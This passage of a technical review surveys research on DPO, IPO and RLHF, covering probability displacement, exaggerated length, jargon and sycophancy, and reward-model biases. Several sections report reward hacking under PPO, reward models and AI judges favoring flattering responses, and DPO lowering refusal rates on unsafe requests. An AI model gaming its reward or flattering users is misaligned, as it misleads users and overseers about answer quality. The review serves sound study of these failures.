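A higher score means the model represents the two responses as more similar. To test the score, Razin and colleagues trained three models with DPO on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each set with a different level of similarity. Chosen responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not usefully predict these changes. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several other studies that attribute the loss to similar pairs, though they measure similarity in different ways.

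The rejected response was often longer in the high-scoring pairs, and the chosen response was often longer in the low-scoring pairs. So the pairs that would train a model to write more tend to be those in which the chosen response gains probability. This counts against displacement as the main cause of verbosity.

Training on one preference pair can also change the probability of responses in other pairs. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one training step on a single pair. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. Unrelated responses barely changed, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely. When they took a step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses lost probability, which they attribute partly to this kind of spillover between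 pairs. Overshoot requires spillover, because an exaggerated version of the chosen response can gain probability only if training on one response affects others. The experiment did not test whether exaggerated versions gain more than toned-down ones.

Kim and colleagues also prove that, for any prompt, one can multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data by the same factor and spread the remaining probability over other responses in any way without changing the DPO loss. The earlier estimate, in which a feature moves by the gap divided by beta, is therefore only one of many solutions for DPO unless the data cover every possible response.

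### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues followed the lost probability in a very simple setting. They gave a model one statement to agree or disagree with in a single token, and trained it with DPO to prefer one token to another. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Preference trained | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
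|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure"; Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no"; Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no"; yes, Yeah |

In the first row, the change is harmless because the model still outputs yes. In the other rows, some of the probability moved to tokens with the opposite meaning.

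Razin and colleagues offer an explanation very close to Ghirlanda and Enquist's account of loudness. The model stores a vector for each token, and a token gains probability according to how much its vector overlaps with the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" are both negative, so subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes much of what makes "No" negative. What remains may overlap more with "Yes" than with "No".

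The result of training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could be described as overshoot, since the model kept moving in the same direction on a scale that runs from "Never" through "No" to "Yes". The preference for "Sure" over "Yes" is harder to place on such a scale, and testing for overshoot would require a graded series of answers.

A more realistic experiment shows displacement without overshoot. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write pairs of responses to unsafe requests, then trained each model to prefer refusing. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the requests before training and 33.4% after it. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. When only one response in a pair was a refusal, it was the preferred one, so overshoot would have increased refusals.

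In over 70% of the pairs, however, both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the winner. Picking the winner at random gave similar results. Random labels contain no consistent difference to extrapolate from, so the results can't be explained by the reward model scoring softer refusals higher and the trained models extrapolating from those to compliance.

Probability can also flow to the response that was already most likely. Jian and colleagues prove that this response receives most of the probability the chosen response loses in a training step. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) calls this squeezing. Jian and colleagues also trained a small model on right and wrong answers to 11 × 12, leaving its most likely answer out of the data. The right answers gained probability and the wrong ones lost it, as intended, but the omitted answer gained too. This effect pushes a model past the preferred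 behavior only if its most likely response already lies beyond the chosen responses.

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) found that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses declined steadily under DPO in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They infer that probability moved to responses unlike either one. That is plausible, but any given paragraph-long response starts with a tiny probability, so two of them can become much less likely while the model's typical output hardly changes. They also trained for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, far more repetition than usual.

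These experiments show models moving away from the training data, but they don't show movement along the feature that separates the pairs. The experiments on length and bold text do show that movement, because the researchers measured the feature in the models' outputs. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing both. It reports a perplexity on held-out chosen responses of 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 after a modified version. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so the DPO model assigned much lower probability to the chosen responses. The paper also notes that the DPO model generally wrote longer and less meaningful answers, but it gives no lengths.

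A theoretical result suggests that training may push hard on extreme responses. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) considers a single feature, with the model's most likely response at one value and the best response at another. Any peak or trough in DPO's update weight then lies outside the range between those values, sometimes far outside. This result describes the updates, not where the model ends up. To find out where a real model ends up, a researcher could write versions of each chosen response with less and more of the feature, and track all of their probabilities during training.

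### A target for the margin

Developers who know which feature will drift can penalize length or agreement directly, or add counterfactual pairs. Other objectives limit the drift without naming a feature. To compare them, write $\Delta_c$ for the change in the chosen response's log-probability since training began and $\Delta_r$ for the change in the rejected response's. DPO's loss is then $-\log\sigma(\beta(\Delta_c-\Delta_r))$. IPO, the fixed-margin loss from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, is

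$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(\Delta_c - \Delta_r - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

where $\tau$ is the weight on staying near the reference model. With a $\tau$ of 0.1 the target margin is 5, and a margin of 6 costs as much as a margin of 4.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the model that IPO aims for:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,p(y)/\tau}$$

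Here $p(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a randomly drawn competing response. Because $p(y)$ can't exceed one, even unanimous labels have a limited effect. In the earlier example of a mild preference for bullets, a bulleted answer beats a random competitor 55% of the time and a prose answer does so 45%. At a $\tau$ of 0.1, the odds of bullets grow by a factor of $e^{1}$, and the model uses them in 73% of its answers, compared with 98% for DPO at a beta of 0.1.

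The choice of $\tau$ determines how much of the feature the target allows. In the three-answer example, a $\tau$ of 0.1 would let the length setting reach 5, where nearly every answer is long. A $\tau$ of 0.91 would stop the average at exactly the chosen length, but a developer would have to know that value in advance. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the target is the same constant for every pair, so pairs that are closer in length need a larger weight on length.

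IPO doesn't prevent displacement either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but not the probability of each. Razin and colleagues repeated their single-token experiments with IPO and found similar displacement. The evidence in IPO's favor comes from a simpler setting, a synthetic problem of choosing among a few options. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found that DPO could overfit on this problem and IPO avoided it.

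### Holding on to the chosen response

A more direct remedy, similar to one of the penalties in the persona-training recipe, is to add the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \gamma \log \pi(y_c \mid x)$$

Cho and colleagues point out that at common settings, a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a $\gamma$ of 1, the added term pushes up the probability of the chosen response at least ten times as strongly as the DPO term does, so training becomes mostly imitation. In their small-data experiment, the probability of the chosen responses approached 100%, and the model moved far from the reference model.

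DPO-Positive, or DPOP, adds a penalty only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was at the start:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_c-\Delta_r-\rho\max(0,-\Delta_c)]\big)$$

Cho and colleagues propose Bounded DPO instead. It replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of its current and original values:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_c-\log(\lambda e^{\Delta_r}+1-\lambda)]\big)$$

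With a $\lambda$ of one half, lowering the rejected response's probability can add at most 0.69 to the margin before multiplying by beta, so any further gain has to come from raising the chosen response's probability. If the loss falls at every step, the chosen response provably keeps at least half of its original probability.

The modified version that Yang and colleagues tested, DPO-Shift, multiplies the rejected term by a factor $c$ slightly below 1:

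$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_c-c\,\Delta_r]\big)$$

For the three-answer model with a beta of 0.1 and a chosen answer of length 2, one can calculate where each objective would stop if training continued indefinitely.

| Objective | Final average length |
|---|---|
| DPO | 3.00 |
| DPO-Shift, $c$ = 0.95 | 3.00 |
| IPO, $\tau$ = 0.1 | 2.96 |
| DPO with likelihood term, $\gamma$ = 0.1 | 2.45 |
| Bounded DPO, $\lambda$ = 0.5 | 2.27 |
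| DPOP, $\rho$ above 5 | 2.20 |
| IPO, $\tau$ = 0.5 | 2.16 |
| DPO with likelihood term, $\gamma$ = 1 | 2.05 |

The likelihood term works best here when it is strong, and even then the model slightly exceeds the chosen length. This toy model makes the problem harder than it is in practice because it can't favor the medium answer without also favoring the long one, while a real network can partly separate the two.

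In actual training, researchers have mostly measured probabilities and benchmark scores rather than drift in a feature. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that the likelihood term prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further. Cho and colleagues compared how well models trained with each loss follow exact instructions. The small Qwen model scored 25.3 with DPO, 26.0 with the likelihood term, 26.5 with DPOP and 27.2 with Bounded DPO. They ran each configuration once, so differences this small could be partly due to chance.

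Yang and colleagues found that a smaller $c$ made the chosen responses more likely but made the model worse at telling chosen from rejected. With Llama 3-8B, DPO scored 6.51 on MT-Bench, a judged chat test. A $c$ of 0.9 raised the score to 6.74, but 0.95, the setting with the much better perplexity, lowered it slightly to 6.44, and 0.5 lowered it to 6.12. So restoring the probability of the chosen responses doesn't reliably make the answers better.

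### A different penalty for leaving the reference model

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces displacement to the usual Kullback-Leibler penalty. Let $t$ be a response's current probability divided by its original probability. The penalty adds up $t\log t$ over all responses, weighted by their original probabilities. This total is lowest when nothing has changed, but the term for a single response is lowest at $t \approx 0.37$, when the response has lost almost two-thirds of its probability.

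This matters because DPO sees only the responses in its data. Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss is equally consistent with a penalty that covers those responses alone. Under that narrower penalty, if some response outside the data scores at least as high, the best solution cuts every response in the data to 37% of its original probability or less. They call a penalty displacement-resistant if its single-response term is lowest at $t = 1$ or above. Theirs is $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at exactly 1 and leads to the SquaredPO loss:

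$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_c e^{-\Delta_c}-\Delta_r e^{-\Delta_r}]\big)$$

In effect, each response has its own beta, which doubles when the response's probability halves. A limited fall in the rejected response's probability is therefore enough to bring the loss near zero. Suppose the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 6, the chosen response's hasn't changed, and beta is 0.01. The DPO loss is still 0.66, barely below its starting value, while the SquaredPO loss is practically zero.

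Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the TL;DR summaries with both losses. The chosen summaries still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less. Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three passes. Under SquaredPO, 4.2% did. GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries with those of the original model:

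| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training, but it barely improved on the original model. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a penalty can meet it and still allow displacement. DPO is known to produce longer summaries on this dataset, so a natural next test would be to compare summary lengths under the two losses.

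### Capping the reward in RLHF

RLHF can limit the reward instead of the margin. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, pass the reward model's score through the logistic function before using it:

$$r_{\mathrm{RL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_i)\big)$$

The $y_i$ are responses from the reference model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each term is the chance that the new response beats a reference response, so this is close to the quantity IPO's solution uses. A response that ties with the reference gets 0.5, and no response can get more than 1. If the score is linear in length, extra length still increases this value, but by less and less.

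Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B on the chosen responses from UltraFeedback, then trained it further with PPO. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts, the fine-tuned model's answers averaged 899 in length. After one pass of ordinary PPO the average was 2,008, and with the capped reward it was 1,207. Because the fine-tuned model imitates the chosen responses, 899 is a rough estimate of their average length, and even the capped model's answers were about a third longer than that.

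The longer answers from ordinary PPO were also bad. A judge model preferred them to the fine-tuned model's answers only 0.4% of the time, while it preferred the capped model's answers to the fine-tuned model's 75% of the time. But when Fu and colleagues took the best checkpoint from each run, the two methods did about equally well. The cap therefore mainly gives developers more time to stop training before quality collapses.

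Extrapolation may not fully explain the collapse. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards make this harder. When Fu and colleagues switched to GRPO, which has no critic, the uncapped reward caused no such collapse. But the reward model was unreliable at high scores. Its predicted win rates matched the judge's only up to about 80%, and above that the judge's win rate fell even as the predicted rate rose.

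### Changing beta, and changing it back

The simplest way to limit drift is to choose a larger beta. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained three 7-billion-parameter models with 13 betas between 0.0005 and 0.1. Pollanen measured how strongly each model favored the right answer over a wrong one on 14 short tests, rather than counting features in the output. A positive score means the model favored the right answer.

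The results did not change steadily with beta. Mistral-7B's logic score was positive only at 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, and near that range a different random seed could reverse the sign. Its score for resisting false claims, one measure of sycophancy, was +1.09 at the smallest beta, −1.81 at the next and +1.56 at the one after that. This score came from two tests, so it is weak evidence on whether a smaller beta makes a model more sycophantic. LLaMA-2-7B's logic scores tended to be lower when the margin between chosen and rejected responses was wider, with a correlation of −0.91.

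Pollanen calls a larger beta "stronger pressure" because beta multiplies the preference term in the loss, but at the optimum a larger beta means weaker pressure. Each run lasted only 200 steps of four pairs, which may be too short for the effect at the optimum to apply.

Pollanen also tested whether lowering beta undoes the effects of training at a higher value. Some Mistral-7B runs used a beta of 0.01 for 200 steps, while others used 0.02 for 200 steps and then 0.01 for 200 more.

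| Test | 0.01 only | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The models that began at the higher beta did worse, although the difference in resisting false claims was not statistically significant. Pollanen concludes that a high beta causes losses that remain after beta is lowered. But those models also trained for twice as long, and longer training can do damage by itself, as the TL;DR experiment shows. Comparing them with models trained for 400 steps at a beta of 0.01 would separate the effect of the higher beta from that of longer training.

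## Tests of reward models on deliberately exaggerated responses

When a trained language model exaggerates a feature, the cause may lie in the reward or in how hard training pushed the model toward it. Testing the reward model by itself separates the two. A researcher strengthens one feature of an ordinary response, leaves the rest unchanged, and checks which version scores higher. This test is the closest counterpart to showing a pigeon a color beyond S+. If people judge the same two versions, the comparison also shows whether the reward model favors the feature more than people do.

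### Rewriting a response twice

Comparing the average scores of long and short responses in a dataset doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the long ones may also be more accurate or better organized. Asking a language model to lengthen a response isolates it better, but the rewrite usually changes other things too.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses movie reviews to demonstrate the problem. The paper tests whether a reward model responds to a review's first letter being a vowel, which should make no difference. One review that started with a vowel and was full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing only those two scores would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, although the typo fixes could explain the difference.

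Their solution is to rewrite the response a second time. GPT-4o changed the opening back to a vowel, the typos stayed fixed, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct score difference of zero.

The method assumes the side changes are the same in both directions. That is plausible for typos but less so for length, since lengthening a response adds material and shortening it removes some. Using this method, Reber and colleagues found that several public reward models responded much less to length than the simple comparison had suggested. They think much of the reported length bias may be an artifact of such comparisons.

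### Five exaggerated features

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) applied the double rewrite to length, structure (lists and numbered points), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones), with 100 queries for each feature. The queries for length, structure and jargon were real questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. For sycophancy, they generated queries that state an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, where a vague answer is clearly worse. GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote the answer to exaggerate the feature, and then toned the feature down again to make the second version. In one jargon example, a plain statement about healthy blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

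Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. Crowd workers judged four of the features. The researchers who designed the test judged vagueness themselves because the questions needed expertise.

The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and all were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs. For each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues report the *skew*, which is how often a model scores the exaggerated version higher, and the *miscalibration*, which is how often its choice differs from the human majority's.

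| Feature | Reward models chose exaggerated version | People chose it | Miscalibration | Agreement among the three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% | 71.9% |
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 12.6% | 80.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% | 77.3% |
| Sycophancy | slightly less than people | about 50% | 40.6% | 74.1% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less | over 50% | 85.7% |

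(The limit for length follows from the other figures and the overall average of 39.4%.)

The reward models clearly favored length, jargon and vagueness more than people did. For jargon, the models' choices had no useful relation to people's. The models chose the response with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people chose it in 20.9%. If the two sets of choices were unrelated, they would differ on about 49% of pairs, but they differed on more than that.

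Structure is an exception, since the models chose it about as often as people did and mostly in the same cases. Sycophancy is a weaker exception because, although the overall rates matched, the models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of individual pairs, compared with about half if their choices had been unrelated.

The last column explains part of this. A unanimous vote counts as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%, so three people choosing between two responses at random would average 75%. Agreement on length and sycophancy is below that, so the human majority on those features is a very noisy standard, and no reward model could have matched it closely. The sycophantic rewrites were also mild, because GPT-4o had instructions not to go over the top. They agreed with opinions, whereas Shapira and colleagues tested agreement with false beliefs and found that reward models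 favored it on a significant share of prompts.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the better response in each pair. These judges chose the sycophantic one roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. If developers label preference data with judges like these, the training data will already favor more flattery than people want.

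### When a strong preference is not an exaggerated one

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When one response was structured and the other wasn't, labelers had chosen the structured one 65.5% of the time. The reward models trained on this data chose the structured version 89.5% of the time in the rewriting test. These figures don't show that training turned a moderate preference into an extreme one.

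Suppose two responses differ only in structure and 65.5% of labelers prefer the structured one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the correct score difference is $\log(0.655/0.345)$, or 0.64. A reward model that has learned exactly this difference will score the structured response higher every time. Counting how often the preferred response scores higher therefore gives 100% for any consistent preference, regardless of its size.

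| Share of labelers who prefer the feature | Correct score difference | Majority of three prefers it | Perfect reward model prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.4% | 0.18 | 57% | 100% |
| 65.5% | 0.64 | 73% | 100% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 90% | 100% |

The two percentages also come from different pairs of responses. Responses in the training data differ in many ways, so a structured response sometimes loses because it is wrong. On the rewritten pairs, people chose the structured response about as often as the models did. Likewise, the public reward model described earlier nearly always scored bold text higher, but its preference may still have been small.

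A reward model exaggerates a preference if the gap between its scores for two responses is larger than labelers' choices imply. For example, it would be exaggerating if it scored the structured response 3 points higher when those choices implied a lead of 0.64. This would affect the language model, because RLHF uses the scores and not just their order. A reward model that favors the response most people reject would also show exaggeration. With length, people usually chose the shorter version, but the reward models usually scored the longer one higher. Noisy voting is unlikely to explain this, because noise pulls the human rate toward 50%, so people's real preference for the shorter versions was probably stronger than the votes suggest.

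Bharadwaj and colleagues did not check whether the rewrites had more of each feature than the chosen responses in the training data, so a reward model's disagreement with people is not evidence of overshoot.

### Where the extra preference comes from

One explanation is that reward models magnify small patterns in the labels. For each rewritten pair, Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how much more of the feature one response had than the other and correlated this difference with which response was chosen. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people's choices and +0.36 for the reward models' choices.

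The training data only partly fit the magnifying explanation. Labelers slightly favored jargon in that data, choosing the response that had it 54.4% of the time, but people chose jargon only 20.9% of the time when it was the only difference. Perhaps jargon in ordinary responses tends to accompany real expertise, and the reward models learned to score jargon highly partly for that reason. That would be a confusion between features that tend to occur together, without any extrapolation.

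The models' preference for length and vagueness is harder to explain. The correlations of these features with the training labels were close to their correlations with people's choices on the rewritten pairs, where people mostly chose against both. So the correlations with the labels don't seem to account for the models' preference. It may come from the language models the reward models were built on, or from other features the analysis didn't measure.

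Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, measured score sizes directly. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark 19 features as present or absent in each response in HH-RLHF, then fitted the reward as a sum:

$$r(x,y) = \alpha_x + \sum_k \beta_k\, f_k(x,y)$$

Here $f_k$ is 1 if the response has feature $k$ and 0 otherwise, $\beta_k$ is the number of points the feature is worth, and $\alpha_x$ accounts for anything specific to the prompt. They did this for two versions of a small open reward model, one trained with HH-RLHF and one without.

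Training on HH-RLHF raised the reward model's value for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 points and lowered its value for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81, so preference training doesn't inflate every attractive feature. A value of 2.09 is correct if labelers choose a harmless response over an otherwise equal harmful one 89% of the time. If they choose it less often, the reward model overvalues harmlessness. Comparing each feature's value with labelers' choices would show which features the model overvalues.

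After training, the reward model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. This could reflect errors in the model, but even a perfect reward model would contradict the label whenever the labeler's preference was in the minority. Revel and colleagues also find signs of noise in the data. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two responses in 73% of pairs. Among pairs where it did find a difference and the reward model had contradicted the label both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label only 34% of the time.

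### Exaggerated responses as rejected examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to fix the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, adding training pairs that differ from existing ones in a controlled way. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response showed the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the original preference label. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature.

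| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' and people's rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of how well reward models rank responses, hardly changed. Only the improvements in miscalibration for vagueness and jargon were clearly larger than chance would explain. On structure and sycophancy, the models had not favored the feature more than people did, so pushing them away from it moved them further from people's choices.

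Adding rejected responses with too much of a feature only loosely resembles training an animal with an S− on each side of S+, which removes peak shift. In these new pairs the chosen response had none of the feature, so they trained the reward model to score none above a lot, not to score a moderate amount highest. The rejected responses were also worse to begin with, so the reward model could rank many of the new pairs correctly without changing how it scored the feature.

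These results also don't show how a language model would behave after training on the repaired reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that scores on a fixed set of responses can't establish this, even if the researcher knows the true quality of every response. The outcome depends on which responses the language model moves toward, and those may not be in the set.

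They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty on length. At the strongest penalty, 8 points per 100 tokens, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Shorter answers leave less room for reasoning, which may explain some of the lost accuracy, but the rise in confidence suggests that the penalty replaced one exaggerated feature with another. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published fixes, and none came with enough reported results to rule out such a substitution.

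### Does the reward peak or keep rising?

Testing whether a reward model's score peaks as a feature increases requires a dose-response curve, which plots the score against several amounts of that feature. Comparing only two versions of a response can't show whether the score would peak at some larger amount.

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) come close to such a test for length. They trained reward models on part of HH-RLHF and fitted a flexible curve to the relation between length and score. The score rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. Chosen responses in HH-RLHF average about 79 tokens, so the curve flattens not far above that average. If length itself produces this shape, the curve is closer to Spence's gradient than to a straight line, and a language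 model would gain little reward by writing 300 tokens instead of 150.

But Zhao and colleagues compared different responses rather than longer and shorter versions of the same one, so the longest responses may have been worse in other ways. Such a comparison can even get the direction of length's effect wrong. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied a recent Skywork reward model whose scores rose with length across a general set of responses, with a correlation of 0.27. They also had a language model pad correct answers to school math problems from an average of 171 words to an average of 477. The padded answers beat a wrong answer less often than the concise ones did, so in this test the reward model penalized verbosity.

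Several of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested disfavored padded answers, while an older one strongly favored them. The researchers attribute the difference to developers' efforts to remove the preference for length from the training data. Those efforts seem to have overcorrected, leaving some models biased against length.

A second approach changes the reward model's internal activity instead of the text. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, found directions in this activity that correspond to concepts such as agreement, verbosity and hedging, then added different amounts of each. In one of the Skywork models that Bharadwaj and colleagues had tested, the reward rose linearly with the amount of every concept, by 1.00 points per unit of agreement, 0.91 per unit of verbosity and 0.71 per unit of hedging.

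The straight lines may reveal little about how the model scores text. Its last step is a weighted sum of its internal activity, so anything added just before that step must change the reward in proportion to the amount added. Nadaf's figures look much like this case, because the slope for all six concepts is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the concept's alignment with the last step's weights, and simple addition would produce a nearly constant ratio like this. Hedging and confidence both raised the reward despite being opposites, so the directions may share something more general, such as being a fuller answer. When Nadaf gave the same model actual sycophantic text, that text scored lower than the alternative, though the test had only two pairs.

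Responses written at graded levels of a trait would avoid these problems. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) describes a set of responses, written at seven levels of sycophancy, to 25 prompts. A researcher could score these with a reward model, but the levels are unevenly spaced. When a judge model rated overt flattery from 0 to 4, the average ratings from the lowest level to the highest were 0, 0, 0.08, 1.20, 4, 4 and 4. Conformity to the user's beliefs rose far more slowly, by about 0.15 per level. A test of how reward changes with flattery would need more levels between the fourth and fifth. If people judged the same responses, the test would show whether the reward peaks and, if so, whether it peaks at more flattery than people like best.

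## Verbosity in trained models compared with their training data

Length is the easiest feature to check for overshoot, because a program can count the tokens in the chosen responses, the rejected responses and the trained model's answers. Some of the experiments that measure length also provide evidence on whether people want the extra length, which is harder to establish.

### Answers twice as long as the data

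Park and colleagues made this comparison for DPO in 2024. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on conversations from HH-RLHF and on the TL;DR summaries, where the chosen responses average only 3.9 and 2.7 tokens more than the rejected ones. At each of their three betas they sampled 256 answers to prompts held out of training, and the answers were about twice as long on average as the responses in the data. For the conversations, whose chosen responses average 79.6 tokens, a gap of about 4 tokens therefore led to an overshoot of roughly 80. (The earlier calculation with skewed lengths gives 156 tokens for these conversations at a beta of 0.1, which is close, but this may be partly luck.)

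Answers also lengthened quickly, reaching almost twice the fine-tuned model's length within the first tenth of the first pass through the data in a run on HH-RLHF with a beta of 0.1. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the dataset's chosen responses at several points in training, and the model's win rate was highest at that early point. Answers kept getting longer afterward, but the win rate did not rise further, even though GPT-4 is known to favor long answers.

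### A penalty on length

The length penalty that Park and colleagues tried, mentioned earlier for the summaries, adds a term to the DPO loss. With $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ again standing for the changes in log-probability since training began, the new loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_c-\Delta_r)+\alpha(|y_c|-|y_r|)\big)$$

The term changes how strongly each pair affects training. With an $\alpha$ of 0.05, when the chosen summary is 20 tokens longer than the rejected one, the margin starts at 1 instead of 0, and the weight on the update that widens it starts at 0.27 instead of 0.5. When the chosen summary is 20 tokens shorter, the weight starts at 0.73. A pair in which the shorter summary was preferred therefore starts with almost three times the weight of one in which the longer summary was preferred.

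Models trained with the length penalty wrote only slightly longer answers than the fine-tuned model did. At the same beta, the penalty made no significant difference to GPT-4's verdicts. Its benefit was clearer when models with similar average answer lengths were compared. Models with a small beta and the penalty wrote answers about as long as those from models with a beta of 0.5 and no penalty, but their win rates were nearly 20% better on conversations and 15% better on summaries. In the two-pass HH-RLHF run, the penalized model finished with a higher win rate than the ordinary one at almost half the length, so most of the ordinary model's extra length was evidently not useful.

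These experiments used one small model and two datasets of short responses, so they are weak evidence about how large the effect is in general.

### Length and the implicit reward

Length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in implicit reward on the model's own answers, but almost none on the dataset's responses. Park and colleagues interpret this as extrapolation, in which a preference too weak to see among ordinary responses becomes strong outside their range.

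Besides the wider spread of lengths in the model's own answers, the way implicit reward is calculated could also explain why length predicts it. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and each token adds the log of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. When the trained model writes the answer, it tends to pick tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the reference model does, so each token adds a positive amount on average and longer answers tend to have higher totals. For example, if training had taught a model only British spelling, its long answers would contain more words like "colour" than its short ones, and length would predict implicit reward even though the model had no preference for length. Text the model didn't write need not show this pattern, because its tokens can lower the sum as easily as raise it.

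The models trained with the length penalty showed the same strong relation between implicit reward and length on their own answers, even models whose implicit reward fell with length on the dataset. This supports the less interesting explanation. So the output lengths are good evidence of overshoot, but the 30% to 46% result adds little.

### The arithmetic of the loss

Verbosity may also come from the loss itself, which sums log-probabilities over tokens, rather than from a preference for length. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that a longer response has more token probabilities to adjust. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, raising every chosen token's log-probability by 0.01 widens the difference between the summed log-probabilities by 3, while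 lowering every rejected token's by 0.01 widens it by only 1.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, give a more formal argument. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probability of each response and find

$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi(y_c)}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi(y_r)}\right|=\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi(y_c)}$$

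One explanation for verbosity is that DPO treats long and short responses asymmetrically. A long response has a much smaller probability than a short one, so the DPO loss has a larger derivative with respect to the long response's probability. On this account, DPO mostly learns to produce the chosen response when it is the longer one, but when the rejected response is longer, DPO mostly learns to avoid it, which doesn't teach the model to write the shorter one.

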